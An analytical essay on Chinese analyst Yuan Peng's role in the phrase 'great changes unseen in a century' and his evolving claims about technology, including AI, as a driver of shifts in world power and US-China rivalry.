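# Yuan Peng on technology and the "great changes unseen in a century"

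## Yuan Peng and the origin of the phrase, 2009 to 2018

"Great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局) is the Chinese leadership's phrase for a historic shift in world order, in which Western dominance weakens and China rises. Xi Jinping made it standard in official language in 2017 and 2018. Yuan Peng, a Chinese analyst of the United States, had used it in 2009 in an essay on the global financial crisis. Yuan later became president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

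Several other stock terms appear alongside the phrase. The "balance of power" (国际力量对比, also translated "balance of forces") means the relative strength of the major states, and in Chinese official texts it often refers indirectly to China and the United States. The "new scientific and technological revolution" is the official name for current technical change, including AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a common name for the same change, counted after steam, electricity and computing. "Technological decoupling" means deliberately cutting links between the US and Chinese technology sectors, for example through export controls. "Comprehensive national security" is Xi's 2014 doctrine that security covers the economy, technology and society as well as military defence.

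### An Americanist at the security ministry's think tank

Yuan, born in 1963, has spent most of his career on American politics. He lived in the United States for a time and held visiting fellowships at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council. He ran CICIR's institute for American studies before he became head of CICIR. The author's note to his *新冠疫情与百年变局* ("The Covid-19 pandemic and the changes of a century", 2020) still lists US diplomacy and China-US relations first among his research fields. In 2023 Hong Kong media reported that he had moved up to the ministry itself.

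Leonard (2026), in *A New World Disorder?*, describes CICIR as China's top foreign policy think tank and notes its close links to the ministry. CICIR is the ministry's eleventh bureau, and its staff gather intelligence from open sources and keep up contacts with foreign academics.

Yuan's position at CICIR gives his writing more weight than an ordinary professor's, but also makes it harder to interpret. His analysis could easily reach officials, which is presumably why Rush Doshi, an American scholar of Chinese strategy who later worked on China at President Biden's National Security Council, calls him "an authoritative figure" in *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (2021). But contact with foreigners is part of CICIR's job, so Yuan may have written some published essays partly for readers abroad. An essay by a CICIR analyst also doesn't commit the government to anything. The Center for Strategic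 Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century* describes Chinese scholars who write on this theme as speaking less for the government than to it. What the leadership later repeated in its own name is better evidence of official thinking.

### The 2009 essay

When Yuan's essay "The Financial Crisis and American Economic Hegemony" appeared in the journal *Contemporary International Relations*, Chinese writers were already debating how the crash of 2008 had affected American power. In December 2008 Peng Guangqian had argued in *Financial Crisis Improves Sino-American Ties* that the American empire rested on the dollar, military strength and culture, and that the crisis had badly damaged all three. He thought China's strategic position was improving sooner than expected.

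According to Doshi, Yuan argued that the United States faced a series of grave challenges "for the first time in the history of its hegemony". He said these challenges were producing great changes unseen in a century, which were in turn hitting the political and economic order that Washington led. The country had been through bad years before, but in his view it had not faced such an accumulation of troubles since becoming the leading power.

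In Yuan's account, finance drives the change. His title links the crisis to economic hegemony, and none of the phrases that Doshi quotes concerns technology. In a 2019 talk translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, the political scientist Yang Guangbin gave one explanation of how a banking crisis might bring down a hegemon. He argued that leading powers drift from making goods into living off money. In his account, Spain had its American silver, but its manufacturing declined while France and Germany gained. Britain later gave up its industrial lead to the United States and Germany, and the United States has now gone the same way. The translators note that the thesis is neither new nor especially Marxist, since American historians were arguing it at the start of the twentieth century. Yuan may not have reasoned the same way, but Yang's argument shows why a Chinese analyst could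 treat a credit crisis as a turning point in world politics and not just a deep recession.

The same translators call Yuan's essay "particularly influential" among Chinese texts that date the beginning of the end of American hegemony to 2008. Doshi, however, found only a handful of uses of the phrase itself over the next few years, the most notable in a 2012 interview with Le Yucheng, a rising diplomat. He attributes this to Chinese commentators seeing the United States as declining but still expecting it to remain the only superpower, so talk of a once-in-a-century change would have seemed premature.

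### An old sentence with a new number

Educated Chinese readers would have recognised the wording from Li Hongzhang, a Qing general and statesman who in 1872 lamented the advance of the Western powers into China after the Opium Wars. Doshi translates his line as "great changes unseen in 3,000 years". Leonard gives the Chinese as 数千年未有之大变局, where 数千年 means "several thousand years". The modern slogan differs from this version only in the number.

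Li was describing a threat to China from stronger countries, but Leonard writes that many Chinese thinkers now believe that time favours China and that the United States is the country at risk of becoming the victim. Doshi sees tragedy in Li's sentence and opportunity in Xi's, but he says that in both cases geopolitical and technological shifts had put the world order in question.

The "century" in the phrase has never been very exact. The six scholars on the 2019 panel where Yang Guangbin spoke all counted it from the First World War, when the old imperial order collapsed and the United States and the Soviet Union began their rise. Yang nonetheless thought the real timescale was 300 or 500 years, because a non-Western country was entering a game that Westerners had so far played among themselves. Yuan used 400 years in the title of his 2016 book on world order.

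### From an essay to a party formula

The phrase reappeared in January 2017, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. Yang Jiechi, then the state councillor in charge of foreign affairs, published an essay on Xi's diplomatic thought on the Foreign Ministry's website. He still used the phrase tentatively, writing that the world was going through great changes not seen since the end of the Cold War, "or even in a century". Leonard dates the phrase's entry into party rhetoric to Yang's intervention that year.

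Xi came to the phrase gradually. In February 2017 he told a national security meeting that the international balance of forces was changing profoundly, and he returned to the theme in his report to the party congress that October. He used the phrase itself on 28 December 2017, when he addressed China's ambassadors, gathered in Beijing. Zhang (2019), in *对“百年之大变局”的分析与思考* ("Analysis and reflections on the 'great changes of a century'"), quotes the Chinese sentence, in which Xi says that "we" face these changes when looking out at the world. The official English version, in Xi (2021), *China's Diplomacy in the New Era*, translates the phrase as "momentous changes of a scale unseen in a century". The evidence he cited was the rapid growth of emerging markets and developing countries since 2000, and what he called an irreversible trend toward a more even spread of power. Foreign readers could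 easily have missed all this, because the English report published that day by Xinhua, the state news agency, leaves the phrase out. *Xi calls for more efforts in major-country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics* (2017) instead covers loyalty, discipline and the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

Six months later Xi used the phrase in a more formal setting, the party's central conference on foreign affairs, which met on 22 and 23 June 2018. It was only the second such conference under his leadership. In *Kevin Rudd on Xi Jinping, China and the Global Order*, the former Australian prime minister told an audience in Singapore that month that these are authoritative gatherings of the entire leadership, at which the party pulls together its official analysis of international trends. Xi told the conference that China was in its "best period of development since the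 advent of modern times" and that the world was undergoing changes unseen in a century. In the official English text, *Break New Ground in China's Major-Country Diplomacy* (Xi 2021), he adds that the two trends are growing and affecting each other, and that they favour China's diplomacy "for now and in the years to come".

After that, the phrase spread widely. Leonard counts very few Chinese articles containing it before 2017, about 3,700 in 2018, and around 40,000 in one large Chinese database by the end of 2022. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, a senior leader normally introduces a phrase whose broad sense is clear but whose details are not, and officials, propagandists and scholars then compete to attach their own priorities to it. The article counts therefore mostly measure how fast the system responds to Xi, and are poor evidence that thousands of academics had independently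 reached Yuan's conclusion of 2009.

### Did Yuan coin it?

Yuan often gets credit for coining the phrase, largely on the basis of work by Bachulska, Leonard and Oertel at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Their *The Idea of China* (2024) drew on more than 100 interviews with Chinese thinkers. In 2026, Leonard made the narrower claim that Yuan was the first person to apply the phrase to China's place in the modern global order. Doshi is more cautious still, saying that the term emerged from conversations about Western decline after the financial crisis and that Yuan's essay was "one of its first usages".

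Both statements can be true, since someone else could have used the words before 2009 about another subject. Doshi's is safer, because proving a first use means ruling out every earlier one, and neither author describes such a search. Li Hongzhang's sentence was famous enough that several people could have changed the number independently. Leonard's wording also has a small difficulty, because the passages Doshi quotes from the 2009 essay are about the United States and the order it led, and only by implication about China's place.

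The evidence that Xi got the phrase from Yuan is thin. Xi's speech to the ambassadors came eight years after Yuan's essay. Le Yucheng had used the phrase in the meantime, and Yang Jiechi revived it. Yuan's position makes his influence plausible, but neither Doshi nor Leonard documents it.

### American decline, or opportunity and risk

Doshi reads the phrase chiefly as a statement about the United States. He argues that it implies a belief that American decline has put the country's standing as sole superpower in doubt. This reading fits his larger theory that China changes its grand strategy when its leaders change their estimate of American strength. In his account, they saw the United States as a powerful adversary after the Soviet collapse and kept a low profile. After 2008 they concluded that it was weakening and began building a regional order in Asia. Brexit and Trump's election then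 persuaded them that the whole West was faltering, and the phrase "great changes" marked the start of a third, global phase.

The timing fits well, since the phrase was rare while Chinese analysts expected American primacy to last and surged when they began to doubt it. Doshi also quotes Chinese scholars who are much blunter than Xi. Zhang Yuyan, a member of China's top political advisory body, called the balance of power among the major countries the "most critical variable" in the great changes. Wu Xinbo described the United States as "spiritually exhausted, physically weak".

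Doshi's reading is weaker where it moves from these scholars to Xi. He concedes that Xi's own language is often oblique, and at one point he has to insert "the United Kingdom and the United States" in brackets into a sentence where Yang Jiechi had written only "some countries". In his published speech to the ambassadors, Xi speaks of other countries growing, which implies at most a relative decline for the West. In *Interpreting the World's "Greatest Changes in a Century"* (2018), Wu Zhenglong, a researcher at the China Foundation for International Studies, took Xi's emphasis in June 2018 to be on reshaping the world order and improving global governance. Wu's wording is more diplomatic, perhaps deliberately, but if the order to be reshaped is the one Washington leads, his reading is not far from Doshi's.

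Chinese officials have described the changes as bringing both danger and advantage. Xi told the ambassadors that China faced "unprecedented opportunities and challenges". Later in 2018, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of new challenges and risks, and compared Chinese diplomacy to a giant ship sailing through them. In a 2019 white paper, the government identified China's own rise as the opportunity and a revived Cold War mentality of encirclement and confrontation as the danger. Doshi accepts that Chinese leaders see both sides, but finds that they think the opportunities are greater. Scholars were less united. On the 2019 panel, Jin Canrong celebrated the opportunity for China, while Zhu Feng emphasized the uncertainty. Elsewhere, Zhu warned that triumphant talk of great changes could itself provoke the West into containing China.

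By then technology had entered the discussion. In September 2018, *Study Times*, the Central Party School's journal, published a commentary that also described a shift in the balance of power as the essence of the great changes, but attributed that shift to productive forces, the Marxist term for a society's means of producing wealth. Britain had built its empire on the first industrial revolution, the United States had overtaken it in the second, and the third, in computing and the internet, had begun in America. Zhang Yunling, a senior scholar who has at times advised the Foreign Ministry, went further in his 2019 article and listed a new technological revolution, mainly AI and the internet of things, as one of the great changes.

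## Technology as one of four causes of a new world order

Yuan had included technology in his own account two years before the *Study Times* commentary, in his 2016 book *Changes Unseen in 400 Years* (Citic Press). As Leonard summarises it, three settlements made the modern order. The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, and historians conventionally date the system of sovereign states from it. The Treaty of Versailles followed the First World War. At Yalta, in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin negotiated much of the order that followed the Second World War.

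Yuan believed that a fourth change was now under way, and he saw it in four revolutions: population growth in Africa and Asia, a Fourth Industrial Revolution in technology, a switch to new sources of energy forced by the climate, and a shift of power from West to East. China and the United States are competing amid these changes, and in Leonard's summary the outcome of their rivalry will matter as much as the earlier settlements did.

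In 2009 Yuan wrote about the financial crash and its effect on American dominance. His 2016 list of revolutions leaves out finance, and the trends that replace it affect every country. This change may have been sensible, because the American economy had been growing again since mid-2009 and an argument based on the crash alone would have looked weaker by 2016. African birth rates, by contrast, don't depend on American finance. But the new argument is harder to test. Almost any event fits under one of the four headings, and it isn't obvious why they should add up to a single change of order.

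In the same year, Yuan published an article in *World Economics and Politics* whose title presents a "new relation" between the two countries as something the new order requires. The phrase was Xi's own formula, usually translated as a "new type of great-power relations", which he had been pressing on Barack Obama since 2013.

### Does technology cause the power shift?

One of Yuan's four causes, the movement of power from West to East, is a large part of what people mean by a new world order, so it is odd to call it a cause. The other three, population, technology and energy, might be driving that movement, or all four might be happening at the same time. Leonard writes that the four revolutions "embodied" the change, which makes them parts of it and leaves open whether any of them caused the others.

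Yuan's dates give little support to the idea that technology creates world orders. Westphalia came 64 years before Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, and only 26 years separate Versailles from Yalta. Each of the three settlements ended a major war. In his 2020 essay on the pandemic, Yuan writes that over the past few centuries a great war has usually brought about the change of order. He says industrial and technological revolutions instead sped up a globalisation that the voyages of discovery had begun.

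Taken together, two passages in the same essay suggest that technology indirectly caused the shift in world power, through trade, though Yuan never makes this argument explicitly. He writes that after the Cold War, globalisation and information technology connected the world, the international environment was mostly peaceful, the world economy prospered, and China rose as a result. Elsewhere he says that China's rise began the eastward movement of world power. Americans had invented much of that information technology, but China gained by using it and by making and selling goods in the economy it connected.

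Other Chinese accounts explain the power shift with very little reference to technology. Zhang Yunling's 2019 article puts the balance of power first among the great changes, a new model of development second and the technological revolution third. His evidence on the balance of power is largely economic forecasts. They predict that four of the world's ten largest economies will be developing countries in 2030 and five in 2050, with China, the United States and India at the top in both years. Doshi notes that the government's 2019 white paper includes, as evidence for China's rise, a graph of the developed countries' falling share of world output.

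One forecast that Doshi cites suggests that China's wealth might pay for its technology, rather than result from it. Ren Jingjing, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expected that China's GDP might be well above America's by 2030, and that China might outspend America on high-tech research by 2035 and on its military by 2050. Each probably contributes to the other, since growth pays for research and research raises growth. If so, technology can't be treated as an outside force that changes the balance of power among states.

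### From invention to national power

Some of Yuan's contemporaries claimed much more firmly than he did that technology changes the world order. An essay on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries, traces changes in world power to a "productivity revolution". This is orthodox Marxism as amended by Deng Xiaoping, who said in 1988 that Marx had been right to count science and technology among the productive forces but hadn't gone far enough, because they were "a primary productive force". Anyone who accepts that will look for a new technology behind any large change among states.

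Jin Canrong, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, gave the boldest version at the 2019 roundtable, which two state think tanks had convened to discuss the slogan. His remarks appear in English in the Center for Strategic Translation's *The Uncertainty of the International Situation and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Like the *Study Times* commentary, he credits Britain with the first industrial revolution and the United States with the next two. He argues that the two countries came to dominate world politics and the world economy because they created these revolutions, and that they also came to dominate language, finance and the technical standards of one industry after another.

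Jin then applies the rule to the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which he reports most scientists think is still approaching. He expects it in five fields: new materials, genetic engineering, AI, quantum engineering and new energy. He puts the United States in the top tier and China, Europe and Japan in the second. South Korea, Russia and India are in the third and can compete only in selected areas, while most countries can't take part. He thought China would very probably leave Europe and Japan behind within ten years, and the contest would then be between China and the United States. For the first time, an Eastern country would take part in an industrial revolution from the start. Jin suggests this may be the fundamental basis of Xi's phrase, because the West can no longer count on the productive lead that its dominance rested on.

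Jin sees technology as the cause of the power shift. His translators call him a "bombastic champion of Chinese foreign policy", and his argument does move quickly from taking part in a field to leading it. It is still useful because he commits himself to a mechanism in which whoever invents the technology sets the rules.

Zhang sets out the steps more carefully. He thinks the new technology differs from earlier ones because it can substitute for human intelligence, and he expects it to come into wide use in the first half of this century. He thinks its advantages may become concentrated in a few countries and corporate groups faster, and on a larger scale, than those of earlier technologies, and that this would produce a new distribution of power. He expects leading countries to try to monopolise what they have or keep it from latecomers, and he sees the United States doing this to China,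 and to the telecoms company Huawei in particular. He also worries that AI could take over so many jobs that economies begin to "de-employ" people, and he lists intelligent weapons among the possible abuses.

Yet Zhang also expects the technology to spread. He argues that intelligent systems need large cross-border networks, which will draw in more countries and push globalisation further. At the roundtable, in remarks translated as the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize the Great Changes to Come in this Century*, he had stressed only this side. He presented the technological revolution as the one positive item in a list that included terrorism, financial crisis and protectionism, and said the dispersal of technology would make it harder for any single country to dominate. The article, which he submitted in June 2019, is gloomier, perhaps because Washington had put Huawei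 on its export blacklist in May. Zhang doesn't say whether concentration or dispersal will win, which is the most important question for the balance of power.

Military power would be the most direct link between invention and national strength. Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("Artificial intelligence and international relations in the next ten years"), doubted that AI would fundamentally change the world's military balance for the time being, but he expected it to set off a new arms race and make Western governments more willing to attack small and medium-sized countries. He also thought AI would make governments more efficient and might help bring on a more destructive economic crisis by sharpening the contradictions of global capitalism.

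### The test of Britain and steam

Steam can't explain how Britain became the strongest naval power, because it was still a minor source of energy when Britain reached that position. This is a problem for Jin's rule. Britain ought to be its best case, since British inventors built the first practical steam engines and Britain became the leading world power. Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a far more efficient design in 1769. But in 1800 British industry still drew more power from water wheels than from steam, and the fleet that won at Trafalgar in 1805 was made up of sailing ships.

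Steam did add to British power later. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, British armed steamers could tow sailing warships up Chinese rivers against the wind and the current. This was well over a century after Newcomen's engine. In that time engineers had repeatedly improved the engine, mine and mill owners had bought it, foundries had learned to make its parts accurately, and a large workforce had learned to run and repair it. If the invention alone had given Britain this power, the power would have come much sooner.

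Britain also could not keep the machines it invented to itself. Parliament forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, a policy somewhat like today's technological decoupling. British mechanics took their knowledge to Belgium and New England anyway. By the end of the century the United States had the larger industrial economy, and Germany was catching up fast. Jin's account of the next revolution has a similar problem. He credits the Americans with electrification, but an Englishman, Michael Faraday, discovered the principle of the electric generator in 1831.

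Japan's history supports the same conclusion, though Zhang, who supplies the evidence, wasn't arguing about invention. Japan and China each overtook the other without having invented the steam engine, the power station or the computer. Japan studied Western industry after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, pulled ahead of China and upset the regional balance of power, with disastrous results for its neighbours. It recovered quickly from its defeat in 1945, and in 2000 its economy was still more than four times the size of China's. China's economy passed Japan's in 2010 and was about 2.7 times as large by 2018, though the average Japanese remained much richer.

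An article published by Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute, puts the period of Western dominance at closer to 200 years, counting from when Europe and the United States had reached the first stages of industrialisation. That estimate fits this history better than Jin's five centuries. It ties dominance to the presence of industry across an economy much more than to the date of the first engine.

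Widespread use of new technology isn't enough to make a country a great power either. Belgium was the first country in continental Europe to industrialise, but it was too small to become one. Inventing a technology first can also bring a large advantage if the inventor controls the supply. The American measures against Huawei hurt the company because it depended on chips and design software that Chinese firms couldn't quickly replace. A Chinese government that expects more such measures has good reason to want inventions of its own, even if most of the economic benefit comes from using other people's.

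Jin's best evidence for China is mostly about the use of technology. He says China is already ahead if the Fourth Industrial Revolution turns out to consist of 5G and the internet of things, because Huawei has the best 5G technology, China's three big telecoms operators have invested the most in it, and the country has put huge sums into connected devices. Of these, only Huawei's technology has much to do with invention. Jin still places China a tier below the United States in the five research fields where he expects the real revolution.

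If using a technology matters more than inventing it, two items on Yuan's list, population growth in Asia and the Fourth Industrial Revolution, would both move power eastward. This is because a technology that any country can adopt will add most to the power of countries with large populations. India would be a test case. Zhang expects it to be among the top three powers by the middle of the century, while Jin places it in the third tier of technology, unable to compete across the board. Both can be right only if India rises in Jin's ranking or becomes powerful by using technology invented elsewhere.

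## The 2020 essay: high technology as the new arms race

In May 2020 Yuan compared the contest over high technology to the Cold War arms race. The comparison comes near the end of *新冠疫情与百年变局*, an essay in CICIR's journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, which gave it the English title "The COVID-19 Pandemic and Major Changes Unseen in Centuries". Most of the essay is about other subjects, such as the recession, relations among the great powers and the crisis of globalisation, and only one paragraph is about technology. But in that paragraph Yuan treats technology as the central issue of world politics, whereas in Yuan's 2016 book it was one of four causes of change.

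### America as Britain after 1918

Yuan thought the pandemic had hit the existing order almost as hard as a world war. In his view, it made the great changes faster and more violent without altering their direction. He described their essential feature as the fact that the old order could not last and nobody had built a new one.

Yuan compares 2020 to the years after the First World War. Britain was overstretched but unwilling to give up its leadership, while the United States was ambitious and rising but lacked the military strength and influence to take over. The Depression followed about ten years later, and then another world war. In this comparison, the United States now has Britain's role and China, by implication, has America's. He concludes that Washington will find it hard to lead again but can still stop anyone else from replacing it, and that it will treat China more harshly. He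 expected this even if Joe Biden won the election that November. Gewirtz (2020) quotes this forecast in *China Thinks America Is Losing* as an example of a common belief among leading Chinese voices that American decline and hostility had set the course of relations, whoever won.

The history only partly fits the idea that a declining power blocks its successor. Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and the United States stayed out of the League of Nations by its own choice. Yuan therefore needs other evidence that the United States will resist China, and he takes it from American policy toward China in the years just before the pandemic.

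Gewirtz, an American historian of China, argues that China's rulers built their strategy on a "profound underestimation" of the United States. This criticism applies only partly to Yuan, who still counts the United States as the sole superpower and describes its financial system as solid.

### From health codes to decoupling

In the sixth part of the essay, Yuan argues that contests over political systems, development models and technology are increasingly the core of international politics. In his view, the ideological struggle of the Cold War has turned into a contest between Chinese and American paths of development, and he thinks the trade war that Trump began in 2018 was part of it. As evidence, he cites American complaints about subsidies to state-owned firms, the structure of China's economy, and the industrial plan Made in China 2025. In a separate essay on US-China interdependence,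 Gewirtz (2020) gives the plan's goal as 70 percent self-sufficiency in ten core technologies by 2025.

Yuan contrasts China's central command and quick return to work during the pandemic with party conflict and polarisation in the West. He gives part of the credit to technology, listing big data, health codes, courier deliveries, systems for looking up outbreaks, tracking data, electronic payment and grid management. A health code was a green, yellow or red signal on a phone that determined where the phone's owner could go. Grid management means dividing a neighbourhood into small blocks and assigning staff to watch over each one.

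Yuan believes these tools gave China an advantage that would push Western countries to adapt. But he expects public opinion, electoral politics and what he calls the treatment of freedom and human rights as absolutes to make this very difficult for them. He predicts that the United States will instead speed up technological decoupling to hold back China's progress, and will criticise China more over "technology ethics" and "digital surveillance". He says both were already happening. He writes that the struggle over high technology is "just like" (恰如) the Cold War arms race and will be the central issue of international politics for some time.

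Yuan links technology to political systems by arguing that a democracy could buy the same software but couldn't easily use it as China did. This link also lets him treat complaints about surveillance as a tactic in the rivalry, without considering whether any of them are justified.

Yuan's argument is weakest where it moves from health codes to decoupling. The United States banned its firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018 and later took similar action against Huawei, both before the pandemic and its health codes. In a March 2020 lecture, published as *新冠疫情下的中美关系* ("China-US relations under the pandemic"), Wang Jisi of Peking University said that friction over technological decoupling had begun before Trump took office. Yuan's examples are mostly everyday uses of technology, in which couriers and neighbourhood staff do much of the work. The American bans concerned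 components such as chips, but Yuan mentions neither Huawei nor semiconductors.

He doesn't mention AI (人工智能) anywhere in the essay either, though the term was already common in official speech. In July 2020 testimony to the US Senate, *The United States, China, and the contest for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Doshi quotes a 2018 speech in which Xi listed AI first among the new technologies, before big data, quantum information and biotechnology. Wang Wen (2020), in *"十四五"时间的世界变奏* ("Variations in the world during the 14th five-year plan"), also writes about the great changes but does name AI, reporting that the United States and China had more than 79 percent of the world's AI companies at the end of 2019. Yuan's "high technology" (高新科技) is broad enough to include AI, but the essay gives no evidence that he saw an AI arms race in 2020, or that he thought AI mattered more than electronic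 payment.

### American motives in the June interview

Yuan returned to American motives in an interview that a Chinese news site, CN West, published on 2 June 2020. Most of the interview, *Political Gamesmanship and American Chaos* (Yuan, 2020), is about the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, the American response to the pandemic, and the country's divisions by race, class, generation, region and gender. On China, he says that Washington wants to contain not only a rising power but also, in particular, the challenge that China's development model poses to liberal democracy. He had written almost the same sentence in the essay, so the interview doesn't independently support the claim. But he adds that some of the American elite also have a domestic motive, because they hope a foreign enemy will calm the fight between the two parties.

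Some senior American officials said they wanted to force China to liberalise its state-dominated economy, which supports Yuan's view that the trade war was about China's system. According to Gewirtz, however, the Chinese government had judged from the start that Trump only wanted a good deal for the United States. If that is right, Beijing didn't initially share Yuan's interpretation.

Yuan also leaves out China's own actions. Gewirtz writes that Chinese economic pressure on other countries helped persuade Americans on both left and right that depending on China was dangerous. For example, China punished South Korea for accepting an American missile-defence system, which cost the Korean economy an estimated $15.6 billion. In *How China is Responding to Escalating Strategic Competition with the U.S*, Hass quotes a January 2021 article in which Wang Jisi argued more broadly that China's actions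 at home and abroad largely determined American attitudes toward it, though Wang admitted that this was debatable.

David Ownby, who translated the interview, found it closer to a *New York Times* editorial than to a Chinese government white paper, but he objects that an American editorial would be addressing its own country's leaders. Yuan condemns American racism at length, but neither he nor the interviewer mentions racism in China or the situation in Xinjiang, where China has interned more than a million Uighurs and members of other minorities. Ownby writes that this is because "they can't." The same limit probably affects the essay's remark about "digital surveillance", since Xinjiang was a leading example for Western critics of Chinese surveillance. Ownby considers the essay more scholarly than the interview. He thinks Yuan speaks truth to power there in the only way open to an establishment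 intellectual, by supplying arguments for the leaders' slogans.

### Did China's system give it an advantage?

The death figures supported Yuan's argument when he wrote. China had officially reported fewer than 5,000 deaths, in a population about four times the size of America's. His argument was also familiar. The 2018 *Study Times* commentary, as Doshi quotes it, had claimed that the new technological revolution suited China's institutions and would help it overtake "by curve", as a racing driver passes a rival who slows for a bend.

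But Yuan undermines his own argument in the essay's fourth part, where he praises Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China, and credits East Asian culture, collectivism and ways of governing society. South Korea is a democracy with fiercely contested elections, and it held one in April 2020. Its health officials traced infections with phone locations and card payments, so electoral politics doesn't stop a country from using such tools. And if culture explains the success, the Chinese political system explains much less of it.

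The dates also fit poorly with the claim about technology. The government sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and Hangzhou introduced its health code almost three weeks later. The lockdown probably did more than the codes to stop the first wave, although the codes may well have made it easier to reopen.

Yuan assesses China's response to the outbreak from the point when the state mobilised, but some Chinese critics began with the period before that. In *Viral Alarm*, Xu Zhangrun (2020), a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that officials had cared more about censoring news of the outbreak than about protecting the public. His colleague Guo Yuhua, a sociologist, told Radio Free Asia in March 2020 that the system treated people as objects to manage and control (her remarks appear in China Heritage's *Seeds of Fire*). On this view, the control that Yuan praises had also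 helped the virus spread, because people could not safely report bad news.

Later events weakened Yuan's claim that Western countries would be the ones to struggle with change. In early 2022 the sociologist Sun Liping asked online whether China might consider living with the virus after the Winter Olympics. The authorities removed his posts immediately, according to Reading the China Dream's *China after the Pandemic?* (2022). That June, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank depositors red as some of them tried to protest over their frozen savings. In November, people protested in dozens of cities over one weekend, according to China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium*.

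One can still make the more modest claim that a centralised state with widespread phone payments can organise people quickly in a short emergency. Yuan himself writes that every system has strengths and weaknesses and that China won't blindly promote its own.

### How much is it like an arms race?

Part of the US-China rivalry works like an arms race, in which each side builds because the other does. American action against ZTE seemed to confirm Xi's warnings about dependence on foreigners, so China pushed harder for self-reliance. China's use of economic leverage then alarmed Washington. In *新冠肺炎疫情与美国对华战略竞争的深化* ("The Covid-19 pandemic and the deepening of US strategic competition with China"), another Chinese scholar, Zhao Minghao (2020), describes American policy as a "technology cold war". He uses the term to cover tighter export controls, changes to domestic research and joint action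 with allies on sensitive technologies.

The two economies, however, were connected in a way the American and Soviet economies never were. Gewirtz reports that the United States had taken an average of 19 percent of China's exports since 2000, that American companies were selling an estimated $500 billion a year in China, and that 156 Chinese companies had listed their shares on American exchanges. ZTE got about a quarter of its components from the United States. The ban threatened to destroy the company because it depended on that trade, which makes the ban more like an embargo than a race to build weapons. The trade also gave American suppliers a reason to resist. The American chipmakers Micron and Intel found loopholes that let them keep selling to Huawei.

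An arms race is also easier to measure, and so to limit, than a technology race. Negotiators could count battleships in 1922 and missile launchers in the 1970s, but they can't count "high technology" in the same way. Most high technology also has civilian uses, so one country's progress may benefit the other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* makes the related point that governments racing for AI supremacy have no clear idea what winning would look like.

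Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua, agreed with Yuan that month about the importance of technology but was less worried about the danger. In Caixin's *China and the U.S. Won't Go to War* (2020), he predicted that the rivalry would shift from traditional geopolitics to technological supremacy, including in vaccines, and that fiercer technological competition would make war less likely. Goldstein (2020), in *21世纪的中美角逐* ("US-China rivalry in the 21st century"), was less reassuring. He thought a second Cold War would bring dangers that the first had not.

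Yuan may have meant only that technology will dominate international politics as the arms race once did. The objection about trade does not apply to this narrower claim. This reading also fits the rest of the essay better, since Yuan denies elsewhere that a new Cold War is coming.

### Forecasts that events can test

Yuan gives four reasons why the rivalry will not become a new Cold War. The interests of China and the United States are too closely connected for either to bear a long confrontation. America's alliances have weakened, while relations between China and Europe are the best they have ever been. Russia will not join the United States against China. Japan and India want to benefit from both sides. The last three reasons depend on what other countries do, so a new Cold War could develop even if Beijing and Washington both wanted to avoid one.

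Yuan expects the United States to build "small circles" that shut China out of finance, trade, technology and supply chains, and China to respond by deepening the Belt and Road. This could produce two economic circles, but China and the United States could not separate completely, and no other country could rely entirely on one of them. Yuan does not say how to test his forecasts, but most are specific enough to be tested.

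| Yuan's forecast in May 2020 | Time limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The US-China rivalry continues whoever wins the 2020 election | None | A new president returns to the earlier policy of engagement |
| Washington speeds up technological decoupling | None | The United States relaxes its export controls |
| Two economic circles form, without full decoupling | None | No separate circles appear, or US-China trade almost stops |
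| No new Cold War and no "two poles" | None | Most major countries join one of two opposing blocs |
| Disorder with no leading power, like China's ancient Warring States period | Three to five years, so 2023 to 2025 | One country, or a pair, regularly organises the others |
| High technology is the central issue of world politics | "A coming period" | Another issue, such as a major war, pushes it aside |

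Only the fifth forecast has a date. The third is hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome between full integration and full separation would fit it. Yuan states flatly, without any time limit, that China and the United States will not become "two poles". This contradicts Yan (2020), who predicted in June 2020, in *Will the World Move Into a New Cold War After the Pandemic?*, that the world would be bipolar again within two decades. Elsewhere in his essay, Yuan is less absolute, writing that China is not yet strong enough to count as a second pole, which leaves open whether it could become one later.

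### "Secure development"

Yuan's forecasts are cautious about China too. He describes it as large but not yet strong (大而未强), unable for now to replace the United States and unwilling to do so. He says its rise is accelerating but faces "bottlenecks" in catching up. He doesn't identify them, though advanced semiconductors are an obvious candidate. He thinks China is in a favourable position among the great powers, but warns that this is not a strategic advantage. Having recovered from the pandemic first, it might face a combined attack from countries demanding compensation, and he notes growing resentment in parts of Africa and Latin America.

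The essay closes by revising Deng Xiaoping's well-known saying that development is the "hard truth" (硬道理). After forty years of reform, Yuan writes, the real hard truth is "secure development" (安全的发展). Without security, China could be attacked "halfway across the river", an image from classical Chinese military writing, or lose its economic gains overnight through trouble at home. He bases this argument on the biological dangers the pandemic had exposed and on Xi's concept of comprehensive national security. He doesn't apply it to technology, though ZTE would have been a good example.

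Other Chinese thinkers disagreed about how far to take such caution. Gewirtz cites Wang Fan of China Foreign Affairs University, who wanted more "scientific and technological autonomy" because dependence on the United States limited China's choices. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, thought decoupling would be dangerous and cause "huge waste". He saw American companies as "the glue between China and the United States". Yuan's position is somewhere between theirs. He expects history to punish those who pursue decoupling, but he wants security to come with growth, and he doesn't say how much growth China should give up for security.

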